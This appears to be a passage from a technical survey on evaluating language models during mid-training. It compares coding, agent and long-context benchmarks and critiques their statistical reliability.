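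Even together, GSM8K and MATH leave out much of mathematics, including proof and the hardest competition problems. A script can't grade a proof by comparing final answers, so a person or a proof-checking program has to examine the argument. The two benchmarks also cover little applied mathematics, in which the solver has to decide which facts matter, make estimates and turn a practical question into equations. The kiwi problem tests a small part of these skills.

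Technical reports from 2026 test unfinished models in several ways. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* reports pass@k on GSM8K, MATH-500, olympiad problems and AMC23, an easier American competition than AIME. *ZGCM-1* tests the base model both directly and after a short fine-tuning course. *K2-V2* (2025) reported that scores on several classic benchmarks declined slightly during mid-training, which the developers at first found discouraging. They added harder tests with written answers, normally reserved for finished models, and these showed large gains in mathematics and logic.

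Microsoft AI has moved furthest from grading final answers. Its private mathematics tests include commissioned solutions to advanced problems, and mathematics makes up 17.5% of its combined score. The six base models it compared ranged from 0.428 bits per byte (BPB) for Gemma 4 31B to 0.379 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Scoring by BPB avoids \boxed{}, chat markers and length limits. The model always sees the correct preceding text, so an early mistake cannot spoil the rest of a solution, but the model also never has to find the solution itself.

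## Coding

Most coding benchmarks test a model's program by running it. Tu and colleagues divide coding into four abilities: writing code, completing it, fixing it and reasoning about what it does.

### The four abilities

HumanEval, the most familiar test of writing code, consists of 164 hand-written Python problems. Each gives the model the opening line of a function, with its name and inputs, and a docstring, a comment describing what the function should do. An invented example is a function named `second_largest` with the docstring "Return the second-largest distinct number in a list". The model writes the rest, and the tester runs the function on inputs the model has not seen. The function passes only if every result is right. This format suits base models because they can complete a half-written function by continuing the text.

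The other code-writing benchmarks use different kinds of tasks. MBPP gives a short description instead of a docstring, and MultiPL-E translates HumanEval and MBPP into other programming languages. DS-1000 covers data science with libraries such as NumPy and pandas, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that combine several libraries. LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, which require the model to devise an algorithm before writing the code.

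Completion benchmarks start from existing code. In RepoBench and CrossCodeEval, the model continues a file from a software project and needs information from the project's other files, such as the order in which a function takes its inputs. Testers usually compare the model's text with the original line, which can penalise correct code. *Evaluation of LLMs on Syntax-Aware Code Fill-in-the-Middle Tasks* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFIM, a benchmark of 17,720 programs, each missing a block, condition or library call. The model is given the code on both sides of the gap and writes the missing piece. For 98% of the examples, the tester runs the completed program against unit tests, which compare its results with the expected ones, instead of comparing text. For the rest, a script compares the structure of the model's call with that of the original, so `func(a, b=1, c=2)` counts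 as equal to `func(a, c=2, b=1)`.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han et al., 2024) tests repair by first having the model write a program for a contest problem. If the program fails, the model receives the error message or the failing test and writes a corrected version, which must pass all the tests. The score counts problems solved on either attempt, so it mixes writing with repair. A model that solves 40 of 100 problems on the first attempt and repairs 12 of the other 60 scores 52%, although it repaired only a fifth of its mistakes. OctoPack and Defects4J avoid this by giving every model the same broken code. OctoPack's repair test uses small functions with deliberately inserted bugs, while Defects4J uses real bugs from Java projects. SWE-bench also uses real bugs, but developers mostly use it to test agents.

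CruxEval tests reasoning about code. Suppose a function reverses a word and deletes every "a". In one task, the model has to predict the output for "banana", which is "nnb". In the reverse task, it is given "nnb" and has to supply an input that produces it. Since "bnn" would work as well as "banana", the tester checks the answer by running the function on it. Jain and colleagues found that scores on predicting outputs and writing programs were correlated, but that Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large were considerably better at predicting outputs, a strength that a test of writing programs alone would have missed.

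### Filling in the middle

An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so when it fills a gap it uses only the code before the gap. In fill-in-the-middle training, the developer cuts a document into a beginning, a middle and an end, labels the pieces with special tokens, and moves the middle to the back. The model still predicts one token after another, but it has read the end by the time it reaches the middle. In a test, the prompt contains the beginning and the end, and the model has to write the middle and then stop.

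Ettinger and colleagues use three infilling tests, in which a model must replace a single line, several lines or a random stretch of characters removed from HumanEval's reference solutions. Olmo 3's pre-training data included only ordinary source code among its code, but in mid-training a tenth of the tokens came from a collection of code files, half of them rearranged for infilling. The resulting model scored 31.7 on infilling. A model trained on an experimental mix without code, mathematics or worked reasoning scored 0.1, although it still averaged 11.9 on writing code. It had not been trained on the special tokens used for infilling, so it had not learned to recognise where the missing code belonged or when to stop, and a single surplus line can break a program.

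A score near zero on an infilling test shows a lack of exposure to the format and is weak evidence about coding ability. Gong and colleagues demonstrated this with two models that had no infilling training, using a prompt that puts the end of the program before its beginning, so that the model can continue from the beginning. CodeGen 16B scored 0.0 and Code Llama 34B scored 1.0. When a script cut off everything after the first complete block of output, the same models scored 25.9 and 38.5.

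Infilling training seems to teach a model to use the code after the gap, as well as when to stop. The same study also tested the models with only the code before the gap. Adding the code after the gap improved the two models without infilling training by only 1.3 and 3.0 points, compared with 7.1 to 19.2 points for four models with it. The models differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

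A model trained to fill gaps in code can still fail an infilling test if the test's format differs from its training data. In *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022), Bavarian, Jun and colleagues trained one model only on documents that put the end before the beginning. It filled 58.6% of single-line gaps when prompts used that order and 2.3% when they used the other order. Another model, trained only on gaps that began and ended at line breaks, filled 1.5% of random gaps, while a model trained on gaps at any character filled 32.1%. Before concluding that a data mix has harmed infilling, a developer should check that the test and the training data use the same order, special tokens and kinds of gap.

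### What one code average hides

The seven tests in Olmo 3's code average all measure writing. The average excludes infilling and CruxEval, and the suite has no repair test. These are the results for two of the twelve larger base models that Ettinger and colleagues compared, with the range for all twelve:

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 2.5 32B | Range for all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 65.8 | 65.6 | 29.4–71.3 |
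| MBPP | 59.6 | 69.8 | 36.7–72.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 43.7 | 48.1 | 17.0–50.7 |
| MultiPL-E, MBPP | 41.5 | 53.6 | 23.2–63.8 |
| MultiPL-E, HumanEval | 36.0 | 49.7 | 10.5–69.2 |
| DS-1000 | 29.4 | 43.3 | 11.0–44.0 |
| DeepSeek LeetCode | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0.0–13.0 |
| Average | 39.7 | 48.3 | 19.4–54.9 |

Olmo and Qwen score about the same on HumanEval, but Qwen scores about 14 points higher both on data science and on the HumanEval problems translated into other programming languages. The average shows that Qwen is ahead but not where, so the individual scores are more useful to a developer choosing training data. They can suggest adding more code that uses data-science libraries or more code in languages other than Python. Olmo's drop on the translated problems may be partly due to the prompt, which includes three solved examples for Python and none for the other languages.

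DeepSeek LeetCode, a set of 180 contest problems, can't guide decisions about a model at this level. A score of 2.0 corresponds to fewer than four problems, and its standard error could be as high as one point. If a new data mix doubled the model's success rate on this test, the code average would rise by only 0.3 points. DS-1000 is much more useful because its 1,000 problems give a standard error of about 1.4 points, and a score of 29.4 leaves room to rise or fall. The HumanEval score is also in a useful range, but the test has so few problems that a small gain needs to be confirmed on MBPP or BigCodeBench.

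An average can also include a score from a test that didn't work properly. Among the smaller base models, Granite 3.3 8B scored 0.0 on HumanEval but 22.3 on translated versions of HumanEval and 48.5 on MBPP, which points to a problem with the prompt or the scoring. A HumanEval score of 40 would have raised the model's code average from 18.0 to 23.7.

The choice of benchmark can even decide which version of a data source looks better. For CraneCode, a language model rewrote existing Python programs twice, first to improve their style and then to make them more efficient. Ettinger and colleagues tried it with both steps and with the first step only, in trials of equal length:

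| Checkpoint | HumanEval | MBPP | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 21.5 | 27.1 | 35.5 |
| After code rewritten twice | 35.1 | 31.7 | 35.9 |
| After code rewritten for style only | 33.8 | 36.8 | 41.8 |

The model trained on code rewritten twice solves about two more HumanEval problems than the model trained on the other version, but it scores five points lower on MBPP and about six points lower on CruxEval. Training on optimised programs may help less with following what a program does, although each result comes from a single trial, so the differences could be due to chance.

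### Running the programs

Generated code can loop forever, delete files or open network connections, so the sandbox it runs in needs limits on time and access. With 32 samples per problem, one checkpoint produces 5,248 programs for HumanEval alone, and the translations into six languages add roughly 30,000. Ettinger and colleagues built a system that could grade thousands of programs in parallel, and chose the number of samples so that each benchmark took less than 30 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one processor.

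Running a program on a set of tests shows only whether it passes those tests. Suppose a model writes `second_largest` by sorting the list and returning the second number from the end. The program correctly returns 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, but for `[5, 5, 2]` it returns 5 instead of 2. It will still pass if no test contains a repeated number.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduces HumanEval+, which keeps the HumanEval problems and adds many more tests. A language model generates inputs, and a program alters them to produce more. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), the method adds about 764 tests per problem. The survey *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023) reports that pass@k fell by up to 15% under the new tests.

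Weak tests distort a comparison between two checkpoints only if one checkpoint writes more of these nearly correct programs than the other. That could easily happen if one data mix contains more carefully checked code, and HumanEval would then understate the benefit of that code. Stronger tests take more compute, since running 764 extra tests on each of 5,248 programs adds about four million checks per checkpoint. A reduced version of HumanEval+ is 47 times smaller and catches errors about as well, so it is more practical during training.

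### Dated problems

HumanEval's problems have been public for years, so a model may have seen their solutions. Jain and colleagues therefore labelled every LiveCodeBench problem with its contest date, so that testers can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. DeepSeek's model scored much lower on LeetCode problems published after August 2023, GPT-4o on those published after October 2023, and Codestral on those published after January 2024. These different dates suggest that earlier problems had leaked into the training data, because harder problems should have lowered all three models' scores at the same time.

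The study also found a group of models that did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. Most were fine-tuned open models, while base models tended to do about equally well on both. The base models' result is less reassuring for current checkpoints, because mid-training now includes much of the question-and-answer and instruction data that developers once kept for fine-tuning.

A set of dated problems also becomes less useful as models train on newer data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the sixth release of LiveCodeBench, whose 1,055 problems run from May 2023 to April 2025. None of these problems is certain to be new to Olmo 3, because its mid-training mix includes a web crawl that ran until June 2025. Its pre-training web pages end in December 2024. Even if the problems from the following four months were safe to use, there would be only about 176 of them,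 assuming an even rate, and a score of 50% would have a standard error of 3.8 points. Testers of mid-trained models need to know the cutoff date of the last data source added, and they need a steady supply of new problems.

Contest problems are of limited use for testing small checkpoints because they can be too hard. Jain and colleagues left out the hardest contests and labelled 182 of their first 511 problems as easy. A developer could track the model's score on the easy problems separately until it can solve some of the harder ones.

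### Coding scores through mid-training

Olmo 3 7B's code average rose by 12 points during mid-training. Its MBPP score rose from 34.7 to 49.1, and the other six tests gained almost 12 points on average. Most of the rise came from the data. In full-length trials, the final mix averaged 31.2, compared with 11.9 for the mix without code. Worked reasoning about mathematics and programs, including debugging and walking through unit tests, also helped. When Ettinger and colleagues added it in a smaller trial, HumanEval scores were about 14 points higher and MBPP scores about 20 points higher than in a trial that already contained mathematics and code.

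In 2026, some teams still run the code that base models write, while others measure how well the models predict existing code. *PRISM* includes contest problems from LiveCodeBench and Codeforces, and reports that about 27 billion tokens of mid-training raised coding scores by roughly 6 to 10 points across several base models. Microsoft AI relies on a prediction measure, bits per byte (BPB), which needs no sandbox but can miss improvements. When Bavarian and colleagues changed how they prepared documents for infilling, the loss improved by only 0.001 nats per token, but the share of working programs rose significantly. Teams that rely on BPB therefore still need to run some of the model's code occasionally.

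## Agent abilities before a model can act as an agent

An agent works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line and reacting to the results. Agent performance is the share of tasks that a model completes as an agent. Agentic potential is the agent performance that a checkpoint would reach after post-training. Two checkpoints might both complete no tasks before supervised fine-tuning (SFT), yet one could complete 20% and the other 50% after the same SFT. A developer choosing mid-training data wants to know the scores after SFT.

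### What agent benchmarks require

Most research on agentic potential measures it with SWE-bench Verified. An agent receives the code of a real software project and a report of a problem. It has to find the relevant files, edit them and submit the change. The change is counted as correct if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still pass.

Passing these tests is easier than writing a change that the project would accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. They also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure. Even after this correction, the rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench scores. The benchmark can still rank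 two data mixes correctly if the gap is similar for the models trained on them.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all in Python. According to the Center for AI Safety's note *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, developers of the strongest models are moving to the harder SWE-bench Pro because scores on the older test are near the ceiling. SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. Most of the mid-trained models discussed below score between 40 and 60 on SWE-bench Verified, so that test can still distinguish between them.

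The three benchmarks in Tu and colleagues' agent domain test whether a model uses tools correctly. τ²-Bench simulates customer service for businesses such as an airline or a shop. The model talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to follow the company's rules. BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, gives the model a request and descriptions of the available functions. For "book a table for four at seven", the model has to pick the booking function and fill in the number of guests and the time. ACEBench tests similar function calls in English and Chinese, and includes requests with missing details, which the model should point out instead of guessing.

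A base model mostly can't take agent benchmarks as designed. In SWE-bench Verified, a program called a scaffold sends each of the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. A base model often keeps writing after a command and invents the output itself. It may also write the command in a form the scaffold doesn't recognise. Either mistake can ruin a run, so most base checkpoints would score close to zero regardless of their training data.

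To test a model that cannot yet act as an agent, developers can either turn parts of agent tasks into questions that a base model can answer, or fine-tune each checkpoint and then run the actual agent benchmark.

### Turning agent work into questions

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) took the first approach. It started from trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's plans, its actions and their results, and kept only the successful ones.

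For software, they used the installation instructions of 489 research projects as records of what a person would do, and added successful agent runs on reported bugs. For web research, they had agents answer difficult questions. A language model compared each answer with the reference, and people then checked that the answer followed from the pages the agent had read. They also collected research reports written by commercial agents.

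They then cut this material into questions that test three kinds of ability. Planning questions are about the next step or the best plan for a whole task. Action questions require the next command or the final answer. The remaining questions test what Qin and colleagues call atomic abilities, single skills that one type of work depends on, such as locating a bug or matching a statement to its source.

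| Type of work | Planning | Action | Atomic abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing software | choose a plan (437) | write the next command (1,084) | choose the remedy for an error (147) |
| Fixing a reported bug | choose the next step (243) | write the next command (241) | locate the bug (283), choose a fix (232), choose a test (1,060) |
| Research with a short answer | choose the next step (1,031) | write the answer (350) | none |
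| Research with a long report | choose a plan (298) | choose the best report (214) | find the statements that a web page supports (362) |

The numbers in brackets add up to 5,982 questions. The model writes its own answer when the answer is short and definite, such as a single command. A command is correct only if it matches the reference exactly. The other questions are multiple choice, and the right answer is the step from the successful trajectory.

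Qin and colleagues made most of the wrong options by adding errors to the correct one. For an installation plan, a language model changed the order of the steps, left out an essential one or added a harmful one. For a research step, it wrote options such as repeating an earlier search, opening an irrelevant page or stopping too early. The wrong bug fixes are language models' real attempts that failed the project's tests. People checked the finished questions. Most prompts begin with three solved examples.

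In an invented planning item, a calendar program shows summer events an hour late. The agent has written a short script that reproduces the error and has just edited the function that converts times. The model has to choose the next step:

- A. Run the script again to see whether the error has gone.
- B. Check whether other functions use the old conversion.
- C. Add a permanent test for summer dates.
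- D. Submit the change.

The right answer is A, because the successful agent did that next. The wrong options in this type of question are steps the same agent took later. A good programmer might reasonably do B first, so a model can lose a point for a choice that would also have led to a working fix. In questions with spoiled plans, a model may instead gain a point without understanding the project, by noticing that a step is out of place. Testing the model on the options alone would show how often this happens.

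Exact matching is also strict. If the reference is `pip install numpy` and the model writes `python -m pip install numpy`, it gets no credit, although both commands normally install the same library.

### How well the questions predict agent performance

Qin and colleagues first argue that ordinary benchmarks can't predict how well a base model will perform as an agent once it is finished. They compared base models' scores on general tests with the finished versions' scores on agent tests. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, but their finished versions differed by as much as 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. The GLM-4.5 base model scored below 80 on GSM8K, while those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 scored above 92, yet the finished versions of all three did about equally well on SWE-bench Verified.

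Across five general benchmarks and four agent benchmarks, most of the correlations were weak and negative. This more likely reflects the small number of models, at most twelve, and their similar scores on the general tests than any tendency for better mathematics to make a worse agent. MMLU scores only two points apart are too close to show much about how MMLU relates to other measures. Still, the 30-point spread in agent scores shows that an MMLU score of 87 is almost no help in predicting a model's agent performance.

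APTBench scores on both the software and the research questions had a strong positive correlation with SWE-bench Verified scores. Shared material may explain part of the software correlation, because Qin and colleagues built those questions on locating and fixing bugs from SWE-bench Lite, another subset of SWE-bench. The research correlation is encouraging because those questions contain no bugs to fix, so shared material can't explain it.

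The comparison with general benchmarks is not quite fair, however, because four of the models in the first analysis have no public base version and so drop out of the second. A fair comparison of the predictors would require calculating both correlations on the same models.

The two scores also likely have a common cause. A company that wants a good agent will probably train its base model on agent data and also invest in agent post-training. Its base model would then do well on APTBench and its finished model on SWE-bench Verified, even if the base model's agent abilities had little influence on the finished model's score. As with the Olmo 3 clusters, the models came from different developers, so the correlations don't show how well the questions would rank checkpoints from one run.

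APTBench scores seem to reflect training data. Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8 on the software questions, compared with 24.3 for SmolLM3-3B and 22.7 for Llama 3.2 3B. Qin and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to data, since the three models have similar sizes and designs. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, including how much text they were trained on.

#### Subtasks near chance and a score of zero

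Two of the software subtasks hardly separate the models. To locate a bug, a model chooses between four pieces of code, so guessing gives 25%. With 283 questions, the standard error at that level is 2.6 points. Twelve of the 14 models scored within two standard errors of 25%, and the best two reached only 33.6%. Scores for choosing a test ranged from 21.4% to 29.2%. Each of these subtasks makes up an eighth of the software average, so a quarter of that average is mostly noise for current base models.

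GLM-4.5 scored exactly 0 on writing the next command in a bug fix, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0 on the same 241 questions. But GLM-4.5 had the highest score of the 14 models, 43.2, on writing installation commands. It can therefore write commands, and the zero almost certainly comes from the format of its output. If it had matched GLM-4.5-Air on the bug-fix subtask, its software average would have risen from 40.3 to 43.6 and its rank from eighth to fifth.

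This zero also complicates another finding. The correlation with SWE-bench Verified became stronger when Qin and colleagues removed the subtasks with very long inputs. They suggest that some base models score lower on these subtasks because they handle long inputs poorly. But the removed subtasks include the one on which GLM-4.5 scored 0. GLM-4.5 averages slightly less than Qwen3-30B-A3B when the two long bug-fixing subtasks are included, but without them it averages 48.1 to Qwen3-30B-A3B's 41.6. Since the finished GLM-4.5 is one of the best agents in the comparison, removing its faulty score would strengthen the correlation even if input length had no effect.

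The length of APTBench's inputs is a practical obstacle. Many exceed 16,000 tokens, and some reach 128,000. Olmo 3 has an 8,192-token context at the end of mid-training, and of the subtasks in the table, only writing installation commands would reliably fit. A team testing such a model would have to wait until after context extension or write shorter questions.

#### A case for general questions

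*PACE* shows that questions from ordinary benchmarks can predict agent performance. It uses selected questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks, rather than whole benchmarks, to predict scores on four agent benchmarks. Across 14 models, the predictions had a rank correlation above 0.80 with the real scores and a mean error below four points. They ordered about 85% of model pairs correctly, at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

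The average over all MMLU questions may therefore hide information in some of the questions. With only 14 models and thousands of questions, it is easy to find a set of questions that fits by luck. *PACE* reduces this risk by predicting each model's score from the data on the other 13. But it predicts the scores of models that can already act as agents, and a set that works for them may not work for unfinished checkpoints.

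### Fine-tuning before the test

The second approach, which Singhal and colleagues also use, gives every candidate the same SFT before running the agent benchmark.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes mid-training models for software work, starting from the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models. The 73.1 billion tokens of mid-training data had two parts. The larger part, 68.6 billion tokens, came from pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. Each example puts the reported problem, the relevant files and the edits in the order an agent would encounter them. The other 4.5 billion tokens came from real agent runs, including failed ones, with the actual output of every command. This count includes repetition, since the team repeated the successful runs three times.

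The team then fine-tuned the models for five passes over one of two sets of agent runs. The weak set was a public collection of 0.11 billion tokens, and the strong set was 0.7 billion tokens of the team's own successful runs. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, averaged over four runs of the full benchmark.

| Mid-training data | Fine-tuning data | 32B model | 72B model |
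|---|---|---|---|
| None | Weak set | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Pull requests | Weak set | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| None | Strong set | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Pull requests | Strong set | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| Pull requests and agent runs | Strong set | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| Python pull requests and agent runs | None | 49.9 | 54.8 |

Mid-training on pull requests improved the larger model by 8.4 points with the weak fine-tuning set but only 1.6 with the strong one. A checkpoint's measured agentic potential therefore depends on the post-training that follows. A model can learn from good fine-tuning data much of what it would have learned in mid-training. Weak fine-tuning leaves more of the difference visible, but some of that difference may be familiarity with the format, since the Python pull requests already present edits in a style that many agents use. The most useful fine-tuning recipe for a test is probably a short version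 of the one the developer plans to use for the finished model.

Compared with strong fine-tuning alone, the full mid-training mix raised the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and the larger model's by 1.9, or between nine and ten tasks out of 500. *daVinci-Dev* also compares its best score, 58.5, with 48.6 for Kimi-Dev, an earlier model built from the same base. But Kimi-Dev reached 56.2 when the team fine-tuned it on the strong set, so most of the ten-point lead comes from the fine-tuning data rather than mid-training.

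The models in the last row of the table are an exception to the rule that unfinished models can't act as agents. They had no SFT, yet they solved about half of the tasks, because their mid-training data included complete agent runs. The team could therefore run SWE-bench Verified on checkpoints throughout mid-training. Scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps (R² about 0.90), which *daVinci-Dev* presents as a sign that more data would help further. But the learning rate was falling during the same run, so annealing may account for part of the later rise.

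Models trained on this mix also show that a coding test can be a misleading substitute for an agent test. The smaller model scored higher than the larger one on HumanEval (81.4 vs. 76.7) but solved fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified (49.9 vs. 54.8). HumanEval is small, so the gap there is uncertain, but a developer who relied on that test would have expected the smaller model to be at least as good an agent.

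The main drawback of running the real benchmark is the compute it takes. With 500 tasks, four attempts at each and a limit of 100 steps per attempt, testing one model can take up to 200,000 steps, in addition to its fine-tuning. That is practical for a few final candidates but not for dozens of trial models. Teams that include agent runs in every training mix can skip the fine-tuning, but then a mix with more runs in the scaffold's own format has an advantage that later fine-tuning might remove.

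### Testing the same models before and after fine-tuning

In *TrajLong*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used both approaches on one set of models, so their results can show whether the same data gives the best scores on the questions and the real benchmarks. They mid-trained Qwen3-14B-Base several times, each time on 30 billion tokens of the same general mix and 10 billion tokens from agent trajectories, and varied only the form of the trajectory data.

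One version used the raw trajectories. Three others turned them into exercises with long inputs. Retrieval exercises required the model to reproduce a particular passage or file from the record. Multi-document exercises required it to combine facts from several sources. In state-tracking exercises, it had to work out what a file contained after a series of edits, or which edit added a given line. A final version mixed all three types of exercise.

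Before fine-tuning, Peng and colleagues tested the checkpoints on 1,282 questions in seven sets, modelled partly on APTBench. The model has to find a faulty line, choose its replacement, choose a summary of some code, choose the next research step, revise a plan after a tool fails, choose a tool, or fill in a missing argument in a tool call. The multi-document version scored highest on revising plans throughout mid-training. At the end, it also scored 4.3 points higher than the raw-trajectory version on code summaries, a difference of ten questions out of 235.

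State tracking gave the largest gain in locating bugs, 2.9 points. This test has 82 questions about Python and 32 about other languages, and each group counts for half of the score. A model could gain 2.9 points by getting three more of the 32 right and three fewer of the 82, with no change in its total number of right answers, so a difference this small is no basis for choosing data.

All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning. The table shows average scores over three attempts on four agent benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how well models find and combine tools, and SkillsBench tests them on varied tasks that come with written procedures.

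| Form of the trajectory data | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 42.4 | 6.5 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Raw trajectories | 43.8 | 9.3 | 53.6 | 35.9 |
| Retrieval exercises | 45.8 | 9.3 | 50.9 | 32.2 |
| Multi-document exercises | 46.7 | 6.9 | 52.1 | 35.1 |
| State-tracking exercises | 45.0 | 12.0 | 53.1 | 35.9 |
| All three | 44.0 | 11.1 | 54.4 | 36.4 |

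The version that scored highest on the questions about revising plans also did best on MCP-Atlas, which makes sense because both tests involve choosing among tools over several steps. But the multi-document version, which led on code summaries, scored 1.5 points below the raw-trajectory version on SWE-bench Verified. A developer choosing a software agent by these two tests would therefore have ended up with a slightly worse model, or at best an equal one, since 1.5 points is only about seven tasks. Question sets like these seem to predict performance on similar tasks better than agent performance in general.

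Mid-training raised SWE-bench Verified scores by 9 to 12 points, much more than the choice between forms of data did. Not all of this gain comes from agent data, because the model without mid-training also wasn't trained on the 30 billion tokens of general text or on inputs as long as 256,000 tokens. Peng and colleagues don't report a run with the general mix alone. Only about a tenth of the tokens in their SFT data came from software work, which may have left more room for mid-training to improve scores than the strong SFT set did in *daVinci-Dev*.

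*TrajLong* also reports a perfect rank correlation between a test of unfinished models and agent performance after SFT. Four training settings ranked in the same order by their gains on part of RULER, a long-context benchmark, and by their gains on BrowseComp-ZH, which requires difficult searches of the Chinese web. But four settings can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated tests would agree perfectly one time in 24. Ten long-context tests and twelve agent benchmarks make 120 possible pairs, and about five of them would match perfectly by chance. Peng and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it is too weak to support a firmer conclusion.

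Five more comparisons use six training versions each. In one, the gains on another RULER test had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the gains on MCP-Atlas, a value that only a few per cent of random orderings would reach. This is better evidence, but it covers one pair out of many, and it concerns a long-context test rather than the seven sets of agent questions. To find out whether those questions measure agentic potential, a team could take eight or more checkpoints that differ only in their mid-training data, rank them by their answers, fine-tune them all in the same way and rank them again on agent tasks. With eight checkpoints, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance only once in 40,320 orderings.

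## Long-context ability

A model that accepts a long text may not be able to use all of it. It might find a single fact in 100,000 tokens but be unable to combine facts scattered over 20,000. Testers therefore need to distinguish the length a model accepts, the length at which it can find a fact, and the length over which it can combine facts.

The finished version of Llama 3.1 8B accepts 128K tokens. Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *HELMET*, tested it with inputs of several lengths:

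| Task | 8K tokens | 32K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted facts | 100.0 | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 67.0 | 43.4 | 14.0 |
| Answering with citations | 36.3 | 10.9 | 2.9 |

The model can find a fact at almost any length it accepts, but its score on ranking, which requires comparing passages from all over the input, has already fallen by a third at 32K. The 8K results are needed to interpret the results at other lengths. For example, the low citation score at 8K shows that very long inputs don't explain all of the model's weakness on that task.

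*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun et al., 2024) defines a model's effective context length as the longest input at which its average score on the benchmark exceeds 85.6, the score of Llama 2 7B at 4K tokens. All 17 models tested had a claimed context length of at least 32K, but only about half passed the threshold at that length.

Effective length depends heavily on the threshold. Llama 3.1 8B has an effective length of 32K, but it scored 84.7 at 64K, and a threshold one point lower would have doubled its effective length. LWM 7B accepts a million tokens but has an effective length below 4K because it scored only 82.3 at 4K. Yet it scored 65.0 at 128K, compared with 53.7 for Qwen2 72B, which has an effective length of 32K. A developer learns more from the scores at every length than from the effective length alone.

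### Why average perplexity hides the difference

Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. On short texts, models with lower perplexity usually do better on tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three teams that found no such relationship on long texts. This is likely because a model can predict most tokens fairly well from the last few sentences.

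Suppose 1% of the tokens in a novel depend on something many pages earlier, such as the name of a minor character who returns. Two models both have a loss of 2 nats on the other 99%. On the 1%, the model that uses the earlier pages has a loss of 1 nat, and the model that does not use them has a loss of 5. Their average losses are 1.99 and 2.03 nats, which correspond to perplexities of 7.3 and 7.6. On the dependent tokens alone, the perplexities are 2.7 and 148.

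*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which accepts only 4,096 tokens, had a perplexity comparable to that of models with long context windows. *Giraffe* (2023), a study of methods for extending the context, compared perplexity with a test of retrieving lines from a long text. Perplexity rose sharply when the input was too long for a model to handle. On shorter inputs, it was less sensitive than the retrieval test to declines in how well a model used its context, and it ranked the models differently.

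LongPPL, introduced by Fang and colleagues in 2025, is perplexity calculated only on tokens that benefit from distant text. As *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) explains, a reference model predicts each token twice, once from the full preceding text and once from a nearby chunk. A token is a key token if the full text clearly lowers its loss and if that loss is then low enough. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full text. For the model under test, the tester then calculates:

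LongPPL = exp(−Σ ln p(key token | all preceding text) ÷ number of key tokens)

According to the 2025 survey, LongPPL correlates robustly with performance on long-context tasks, but it can be unstable on documents with few key tokens. If a document has only five, a single token with a loss of 10 nats adds 2 to the average loss and multiplies LongPPL by 7.4. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* therefore leaves out documents with fewer than ten key tokens. LongPPL also doesn't fully separate finding information from combining it, because a returning character's name can be a key token even though the model only has to find and copy it.

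Distant text helps more than a few tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context made over 40% of tokens easier to predict in almost all settings, and that this share was consistently larger than the share that became harder. The comparison is needed because random changes alone would make about half of all tokens easier to predict. Distant text probably helps many tokens slightly, for example by establishing the subject, and LongPPL counts only the tokens it helps a lot.

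Ettinger and colleagues tried using key tokens to choose long documents for training. Removing documents with few key tokens, or with key tokens bunched together, worked no better than a simple filter that removed the most and least compressible documents.

### What the benchmarks ask a model to do

RULER consists of synthetic tasks that a program can generate at any length. *Draft-based Approximate Inference for LLMs* (2025) lists 13 RULER tasks: eight on retrieval, two on aggregation, two on question answering and one on multi-hop tracing.

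In an invented example of a retrieval test, the tester hides two sentences in 60,000 tokens of unrelated essays. One gives the magic number for "harbour" as 48213, and the other gives the number for "lantern" as 77054. At the end, the tester asks for the harbour number. The model has to find the harbour sentence and distinguish it from the lantern one, but it can ignore the essays.

An aggregation item asks for the most common words in a list. In "fig oak fig elm ash oak fig yew oak", the two most common are "fig" and "oak", which appear three times each. A model that used only the last four words would see "oak" twice and "fig" and "yew" once each, so it could not tell whether "fig" or "yew" belonged in the answer with "oak". The real lists have thousands of words, and no single passage contains the answer.

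In multi-hop tracing, the model must find every variable with the value 12345 from statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, which are scattered through the text. The question-answering tasks place a relevant paragraph among unrelated ones. RULER suits base models fairly well because the prompt ends with the beginning of the answer, and a script scores the output by checking only whether it contains the expected words or numbers.

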